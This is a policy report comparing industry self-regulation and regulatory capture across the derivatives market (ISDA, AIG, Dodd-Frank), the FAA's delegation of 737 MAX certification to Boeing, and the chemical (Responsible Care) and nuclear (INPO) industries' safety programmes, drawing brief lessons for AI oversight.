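The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) wrote the Master Agreement, a standard contract that was the nearest thing to a rule book. In its comment letter on the 1998 paper, ISDA described its members as more than 360 of the world's largest banks and other institutions active in swaps. Two firms sign the agreement once, with whatever changes they negotiate, and then record each new trade in a short confirmation. If one firm fails, the other can end all their trades together and settle a single net sum. An optional annex covers collateral, and separate definitions specify which events trigger a credit default swap.

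Much of this was useful to everybody. If one bank owes another US$50 million on one swap and is owed US$45 million on a second, netting reduces the amount at stake to US$5 million. But ISDA's documents did not limit how many swaps a firm could sell or require it to hold capital against them, and two firms could agree to trade without collateral.

For years the parties to a credit default swap had to decide for themselves whether a borrower's troubles counted as a default, and they went to court if they disagreed. In 2009 ISDA set up Determinations Committees to settle the question for the whole market. Each committee had ten voting members from dealers and five from investment firms. A ruling needed 80 percent of the votes, and if the committee fell short, outside reviewers decided. Firms on a committee could own swaps on which they would gain or lose money depending on the ruling. In March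 2012 the European committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring had triggered the swaps on its bonds.

ISDA's master agreement had also helped create the legal doubts of 1998. The CFTC's exemption covered only swaps with non-standard terms, and Public Citizen, an advocacy group, notes that the master agreements had made swaps increasingly standardised by the mid-1990s. The industry then wanted Congress to remove the doubts. Its private rules depended on public authority in other ways too. Courts enforced the contracts, and a 2005 change to bankruptcy law let derivatives traders seize collateral from a bankrupt firm ahead of its other creditors.

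### AIG and the return of public rules

Between the end of 2000 and June 2008, the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide grew more than sevenfold, to US$672.6 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk. In 1998 the CFTC estimated the market value of these contracts at about 3 percent of their face value. The danger depended on who had sold protection through the contracts and whether they could pay.

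American International Group (AIG), the largest American insurance company, had sold credit default swaps on US$79 billion of risky mortgage securities. It sold them through AIG Financial Products, a little-known division with headquarters in London, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). AIG collected fees but set aside no reserves, because its managers believed they would never have to pay. Nobody required the company to post collateral when it sold the swaps. When the mortgage securities lost value, buyers demanded collateral under their contracts, and in September 2008 AIG could not provide it. The government feared that AIG's failure would bring down other firms, and eventually committed more than US$180 billion to the rescue.

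State insurance regulators could not have stopped AIG, because the 2000 Act barred them from regulating its swaps (Insurance Journal, 2011). AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was far too small for the job. John Reich, its former director, compared the agency to "a gnat on an elephant". Regulators also had little idea who owed what to whom. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives contracts posed.

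Congress reversed course in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the new system, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, many standardised swaps must go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and pays if one of them fails. Cleared swaps generally trade on an exchange or a similar platform, dealers must meet capital and collateral requirements, and firms must report all trades to databases that regulators can search. Companies that use swaps to reduce ordinary business risks, such as airlines hedging fuel costs, can be exempt from the clearing and trading requirements.

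Born had asked for comments on several of these measures in 1998. The public regained the power to decide on them, but only after twelve years and a financial crisis. Traders continued to use ISDA's contract, but now had to follow public rules as well.

### Did the 2000 Act cause the crisis?

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It argued that credit default swaps reassured investors who might otherwise have avoided risky mortgage securities, so lenders could sell more of them. Swaps also made it possible to create synthetic securities, bets on mortgages that other people owned, which multiplied the losses when house prices fell. The majority also argued that the web of hidden contracts between large firms spread panic in 2008. Born was one of the six commissioners in the majority, and so had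 a personal stake in whether the 1998 warning had been right.

The other four commissioners disagreed. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas blame ten causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, bad mortgages and firms that had borrowed too much. They point out that large financial firms also failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and Iceland, in many cases under stricter regulation than in the United States. They argue that derivatives unrelated to credit played no meaningful part. In his testimony to Congress, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), Holtz-Eakin added that only a handful of derivatives were involved, namely complex mortgage securities and AIG's swaps. Wallison, who dissented separately, accused the majority of assuming from the start that deregulation and unregulated derivatives were to blame.

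Kohlhagen (2010), a witness before the Commission, went further and testified that credit default swaps had no role in causing the crisis. That is hard to accept given the failure of AIG, which even the dissent by Hennessey and colleagues attributes partly to ineffective regulation.

The comparison with Europe is a strong argument against treating the Act as the main cause of the crisis, because an American statute cannot have caused a housing bubble in Spain. It is a weaker argument about derivatives, because European countries had not required swaps to go through clearinghouses either, so their experience does not show what such a requirement would have done. Most likely, there would have been a severe crisis without the Act, but rules on collateral and capital could have kept AIG from selling more protection than it could pay out on. This assumes that the CFTC would have written good rules,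 and in 1998 it had only asked questions about the market, not proposed any rules.

### Lobbying and belief

The first step in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, showing that policy moved away from the public interest, is hard to apply here. Policy clearly did move away by the standard of the 1974 statute, which put derivatives on regulated exchanges. But the 2000 Act is also a statute, and when an industry gets the law changed, the legal standard for judging policy changes too.

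Derivatives dealers lobbied against the bills that followed the losses of 1994. The financial sector spent US$2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, although that sum covers every subject, including mortgages and taxes. According to a former CFTC official, Summers telephoned Born in 1998 to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting a financial crisis if the agency went ahead. Rubin later testified that he had personally agreed with Born, and called the industry's opposition to regulation insurmountable. If this is accurate, lobbying defeated a policy that the Treasury Secretary privately favoured. But Rubin was speaking after the crisis, when it was more comfortable to say he had agreed with Born, and a 2008 newspaper article, reposted by IATP, reported that he still thought Born had been on the wrong track.

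Greenspan's case is clearer. In a 1997 speech, a year before the CFTC's paper, he argued that the self-interest of traders produces its own private regulation. Notes of a closed meeting in April 1998, published in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, are consistent with this. They record a worry that the market "could flee to London", and attribute to Greenspan the view that contradictions in the law should not lead officials to undercut the system. People merely doing an industry a favour do not usually make the same argument for years, both in public and in private. Greenspan appears to have been sincere, but mistaken about how well firms like AIG would protect themselves.

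Greenspan's beliefs are enough to explain his part in the joint objection, while lobbying better explains why the earlier bills failed. The energy exemption also looks more like the result of lobbying, because Congress passed it against the officials' advice. Belief and lobbying are hard to separate fully, since officials got some of their facts from the industry. When the Treasury Department justified the joint objection to Congress, it quoted ISDA's claim that legal doubts had driven large parts of the American swap business abroad. An official who relied on that claim could have opposed Born in good faith while repeating the dealers' case.

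## Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before American airlines can use it. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after leaving most of the checking to Boeing's employees. Unlike the CFTC, which lost its power to regulate swaps, the FAA kept full legal authority over the aircraft and could have done more of the checking itself. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

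Much of what the public knows about the approval comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, relying heavily on Boeing's internal emails and on reviews by other official bodies.

### The delegation programme

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate work on both certificates to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

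Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many were employees of the manufacturers, and each had regular contact with an FAA official. A 2005 FAA rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which let the agency authorise a whole company to choose and manage these representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, whom it paid and supervised, and they generally had to go through Boeing managers to raise a concern with the FAA. The change saved the FAA's experts from many routine enquiries. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that it also removed a check, because engineers under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

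Congress encouraged more delegation. A 2012 statute required the FAA to work with industry on problems in the certification process. The FAA set up a committee, chaired jointly by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee, and expanded the ODA programme on the committee's recommendations.

The delegation programme was meant to cover well-understood, low-risk work so that the FAA could concentrate on new or dangerous features. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives. Congress had voted for delegation in general, but it had no say in which parts of the MAX Boeing would approve for itself.

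### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing needed a quick answer to a new fuel-efficient Airbus, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. Engine thrust could then push the nose up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires in testing, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted them smoothly.

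Boeing first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in three steps:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down.
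3. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could do this again, even after the pilots had corrected the first movement.

One broken sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

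MCAS on the MAX originally worked only at high speed and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed.

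### Why MCAS escaped a full review

Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component must not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and deal with it within about four seconds. The rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

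Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. At least four of its authorised representatives knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to. The simulator tests also left out the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The FAA is partly to blame because it assumed the four-second response in its guidance. An international review that the agency commissioned after the crashes could not find any studies supporting its figures on pilots' reaction times.

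Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least US$1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost US$400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan.

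On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Because the manual left out MCAS, most airline pilots had never heard of the system, yet Boeing was relying on them to react to it within seconds.

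The FAA originally retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, which needed corrections, and in the same response delegated approval of the final version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

Boeing denied hiding MCAS, and told the committee that it had repeatedly mentioned the system to regulators by name and called it new. This was partly true. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign but did not tell the colleagues responsible for pilot training or for overseeing Boeing's delegated work. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no breach of the rules. But in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about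 MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

### The crashes and the House investigation

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out that the crew should cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

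Boeing and the FAA each sent out safety instructions in the following days, but neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system on 10 November. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

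Some observers blamed poor maintenance and inexperienced crews. A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor to the Lion Air jet, but designers have to expect that sensors will sometimes fail. The captains in both crashes had each flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

The House committee found that Boeing employees had seen the main dangers years earlier. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, the same engineer raised concerns about the system activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, which never reached the FAA. A cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, and another representative agreed to put off its repair until 2020.

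Conflicts of interest may explain some of this silence. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These numbers deserve more weight than the committee's own criticism because Boeing collected them itself before either crash.

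### Reform and the return of delegated powers

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the delegation programme but addressed several of the failures in the MAX case. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can face civil penalties.

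The Act also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without one. When two later versions of the MAX ran late, Boeing asked for relief, and Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements. The FAA certified one of those versions, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026, after almost ten years. According to the FAA (2026), its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts.

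In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held the panel in place, so a stricter design review would not have prevented the accident. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* reports.

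The FAA had already taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Unlike the CFTC, it did not need new legislation to do so. It returned the power to Boeing in stages:

- In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation under the ODA programme for three years.
- From 29 September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, an arrangement that the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch the production process more closely.
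- From 20 July 2026 Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that it had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over the previous eight months.

Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the progress behind this decision as crucial to Boeing's plans to build and deliver more aircraft. Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible test, since both were checking aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew the results would affect whether it regained the power to clear its own jets, so it had a strong incentive to be unusually careful.

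The test also involved only individual aircraft, and Airways points out that the July decision does not cover design approval. MCAS was part of the MAX's design, so an inspector checking an aircraft against its approved design would have had no reason to object to it. Eight good months of production checks are therefore weak evidence that Boeing's employees would now speak up about a dangerous design.

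### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers because it would need a much larger staff to check every part of a modern airliner, and because the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for the same reasons. If FAA engineers had to approve every routine component, they would have less time for the safety-critical ones.

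American commercial aviation also became much safer under delegation, with deaths per passenger falling by 95 percent in the 20 years to 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident over the whole period.

This shows that flying can be very safe even with extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence about the ODA programme, because many of the aircraft in service had received approval under the older system, and pilot training and air traffic control had also improved. The figures also cover only US airlines, so the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes would not have affected them.

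The FAA lacks some expertise, but when it certified the Boeing 787, it had the knowledge it needed and did not use it. Before the plane entered service in 2011, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to Congress, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who approved the batteries without a container. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel container.

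### Capture or a shortage of staff

The House committee concluded that regulatory capture caused the FAA's weak oversight. One part of Carpenter and Moss's test is easier to apply here than in the derivatives case, because the law makes the FAA responsible for safety, and its approval of the MAX plainly failed to serve that purpose. It is harder to show that Boeing's influence caused the failure, because the FAA was also understaffed.

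The failure over MCAS looks more like that of an understaffed regulator, which tends to miss problems, than a captured one, which may find a problem and let it pass. The FAA specialists who might have recognised the danger never saw the whole design. Boeing also deliberately played the system down, which seems to have made the failure worse, but this does not show that the FAA was captured, since a company can also mislead a regulator it has not captured.

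Two other cases are better examples of regulatory capture. In one, FAA specialists objected that debris from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. An expert panel and a review board agreed, which put at least 18 FAA officials on record against the design, but their superiors approved it.

The other case concerned copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing removed the foil from about 40 sets of wings before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019, Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. In both cases the engineers had already found the problem, so hiring more of them would not have changed the result.

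Understaffing can also lead to capture, because it makes a regulator depend on the company's expertise. The international review warned that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved in the work. An agency that delegates a task loses practice at it, which gives it a better reason to delegate the task next time. Eventually its managers have to rely mostly on what the company tells them. Boeing could influence how closely the FAA looked at MCAS just by choosing how to describe it, without bribing or threatening anyone. Outside evaluators who depend on AI developers for access to their models also risk having to rely on the company's account.

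Understaffing and dependence probably explain most of what went wrong with MCAS, and the FAA was probably also weakly captured, in Moss and Carpenter's sense that its regulation still did far more good than harm. The evidence for capture has a clear weakness, however. The committee heard about the rudder cable and the copper foil because experts had complained, and it did not examine other manufacturers' delegation programmes. Managers are also entitled to overrule their staff, and are sometimes right to do so.

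Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- **A full record of disputes inside the FAA.** Capture would be more likely if managers regularly overruled their experts in Boeing's favour but seldom did so for smaller manufacturers, or seldom insisted on a stricter rule than the experts wanted.
- **What the FAA does with more staff.** If it hires engineers and takes back high-risk work, the main problem was probably a shortage. If it goes on delegating that work, the shortage was not the real reason. The FAA's closer involvement in the MAX-7 points towards a shortage, but the agency was then under intense public scrutiny.
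- **The origin of the shortage.** If Boeing lobbied to keep the FAA's budget small, understaffing would itself be a means of capture. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA had no thorough method for working out how many people it needed to oversee the ODA programme, so even the size of the shortage is uncertain.

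## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX under authority that the FAA had given them and could take back. Companies can also write their own safety rules without being asked by an agency, usually after a disaster has turned the public against their whole industry. American nuclear operators did so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and American chemical companies followed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The nuclear programme is now a standard example of successful self-regulation, but the chemical programme seems to have done little or nothing about pollution.

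### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

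The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes specified procedures for companies to have but not results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other.

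Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some thought even the worst companies would improve through embarrassment in front of other executives, new norms and shared know-how. Many economists argued instead that, without penalties, dirty companies would join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection), and members would adopt the codes on paper but skip the expensive part (moral hazard).

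King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the releases that plants had to report to the federal Toxic Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned roughly a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals so that those with a lower threshold for reporting spills counted more. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant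 size.

Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business and improved their scores more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up.

The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good. Later work on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, which tried to correct for the kind of company that joins, did find harm, with members' weighted pollution 15.9 percent higher than that of comparable plants.

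King and Lenox also suggest, more charitably, that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it and so pushed them to clean up faster. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit.

The programme did seem to help the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others, and that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had a self-regulatory body. So members got some of the protection they wanted, apparently without cutting pollution any faster than other companies.

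Accidents are the main exception to this poor record. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. Their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* define an accident as an event that kills at least one worker or puts three in hospital. The same companies, under the same codes and with no sanctions, did better on accidents than on pollution, possibly because a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine releases.

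### Outside certification

After Lenox presented follow-up research at a conference in 2002, a representative of the programme responded that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The new system also required companies to hire independent auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* that certification began in 2005, that every member had to complete it by the end of 2007, and that companies had to renew it every three years. They write that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low.

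This change made it possible to test whether outside checks would improve results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published article of the same title, compared members with other companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants over the same years.

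Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Still, there is little reason to expect an audit of management systems to reduce pollution if a company can pass it without doing so.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear operators depended on each other even more than chemical companies did, because another serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which no law required and which they fund themselves. Joseph Rees describes INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judges it a surprising success.

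INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Its teams include staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know from experience where problems tend to be. They spend about two weeks watching people operate and maintain the reactor. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and sends its report to the company's chief executive.

Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives of all the companies how their plants rank. The meeting is private, but a low rank still embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers who could lose their own plants because of another company's accident.

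Poor performance can also cost money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO's inspectors far above the government's, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Devanney traces INPO's origin to another kind of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own policy covers. But the fear of losing their plants was probably a stronger motive for the owners, because in 1979 the contribution was at most US$5 million per reactor, while the clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about US$1 billion.

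The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. Each time, the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO may need this support. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988.

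American reactors have since become much more reliable. In 1980 they generated about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and in 2002 about 90 percent. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably well run, but reliability is an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

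It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members.

INPO doesn't publish its grades. An arm of Public Citizen sued to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if their admissions could end up in a newspaper, which is plausible. But people who live near a reactor can't find out whether other operators consider it one of the worst in the country. They can still appeal to the NRC, which kept all its powers, so INPO added a private check without taking over a public decision.

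### Which differences mattered

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every American nuclear operator |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| What they check | Whether the company has adopted the practices | How people run the plant |
| If a member does badly | The association offers help | Low rank before other executives, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC |
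| Competition between members | Strong | Weak at first, because states regulated electricity prices |

The two programmes differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Some of these differences later changed, and those changes provide better evidence.

Outside auditors began checking chemical companies in 2005, but this brought no measurable improvement. So outside checks are not enough by themselves, at least when they cover only management systems. Competition in the nuclear industry increased from the late 1990s, as utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate after these sales, and improved on some measures. Weak competition may have helped INPO get started, but the industry apparently did not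 need weak competition to stay safe.

INPO's ranking, its link to insurance and the NRC's power to close plants have all existed since the early 1980s, and no evidence separates their effects. Peach Bottom suggests that ranking alone can fail with a stubborn company, but this is only one case. Members' incentives may matter as much as any of these mechanisms. A reactor accident can ruin the plant's owner, so INPO mostly asks companies to do what is already in their interest. The accident results for Responsible Care also fit this explanation.

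King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and can find out what each company is doing. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes have some way to discuss and revise their rules. Getting information about companies may be the hardest part, since King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made companies publish their emissions. Outsiders could not run such a test in many industries, and the same concern applies to AI developers' safety frameworks.

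### Do private rules prevent public ones?

Even a weak programme can benefit an industry if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this could happen. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

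Suppose a new law would be worth US$10 million to the residents of a polluted area, but campaigning for it would cost them US$4 million, leaving them US$6 million better off. Now suppose the companies first carry out a clean-up worth US$7 million to the residents. A campaign could still raise the total to US$11 million, but the extra US$4 million would only cover its cost, so the residents don't bother. The area stays dirtier than it would have been under the law, yet the residents are US$1 million better off than if they had campaigned from the start. The companies also gain, since they would not have volunteered otherwise.

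The welfare argument for self-regulation is that it saves everybody the cost of a political fight. How much companies volunteer depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. Companies do nothing if organising is so hard that they face no threat, but if it is very easy, they may have to offer so much that they would rather risk government regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that subsidies for consumer campaigners could backfire. They also argue that antitrust authorities should let companies coordinate voluntary pollution cuts, since each company would otherwise leave the expense to its rivals.

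To test the model, they looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although they say no regulation covered them. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of its people who belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of industrial output.

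That fits the model, but there are other possible explanations. Pollution might affect how many people join conservation groups, so the researchers used predicted membership, based partly on education and voting. But states with more educated residents may also have newer factories or customers who care more about pollution. The federal Environmental Protection Agency also asked companies in 1991 to cut these same 17 chemicals voluntarily, and that request may have worked through publicity as well as any threat of regulation.

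The welfare argument also depends on strong assumptions. In the model, companies cannot go back on a voluntary clean-up, whereas Responsible Care did not commit its members to any particular reduction. The model also assumes that the public knows what the clean-up is worth. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that consumers could lose if voluntary action weakened their threat to campaign.

There is some evidence that self-regulation can preempt government regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

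The result for officials is the most troubling for the welfare argument. In the example above, suppose the companies offer a clean-up worth only US$3 million, and officials then lose interest in doing much more. If a campaign could now raise the total to only US$7 million, it would leave the residents with US$3 million after costs, the same as they already have. They would therefore not campaign, and would end up with half of what they could have gained by campaigning at the start.

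But these experiments measured people's responses to programmes, not whether any law failed to pass. In other experiments, announcements of better corporate practices sometimes increased public support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

Responsible Care did not hold off public regulation for long. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and two years later the federal workplace safety agency issued a rule on preventing chemical accidents. According to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues (2013), government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. The programme may still have delayed or softened some of these rules, but nobody knows how long they would have taken without it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, uses a model to show that self-regulation saves administrative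 costs but leads to delays.

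## Private standards bodies and the EU AI Act

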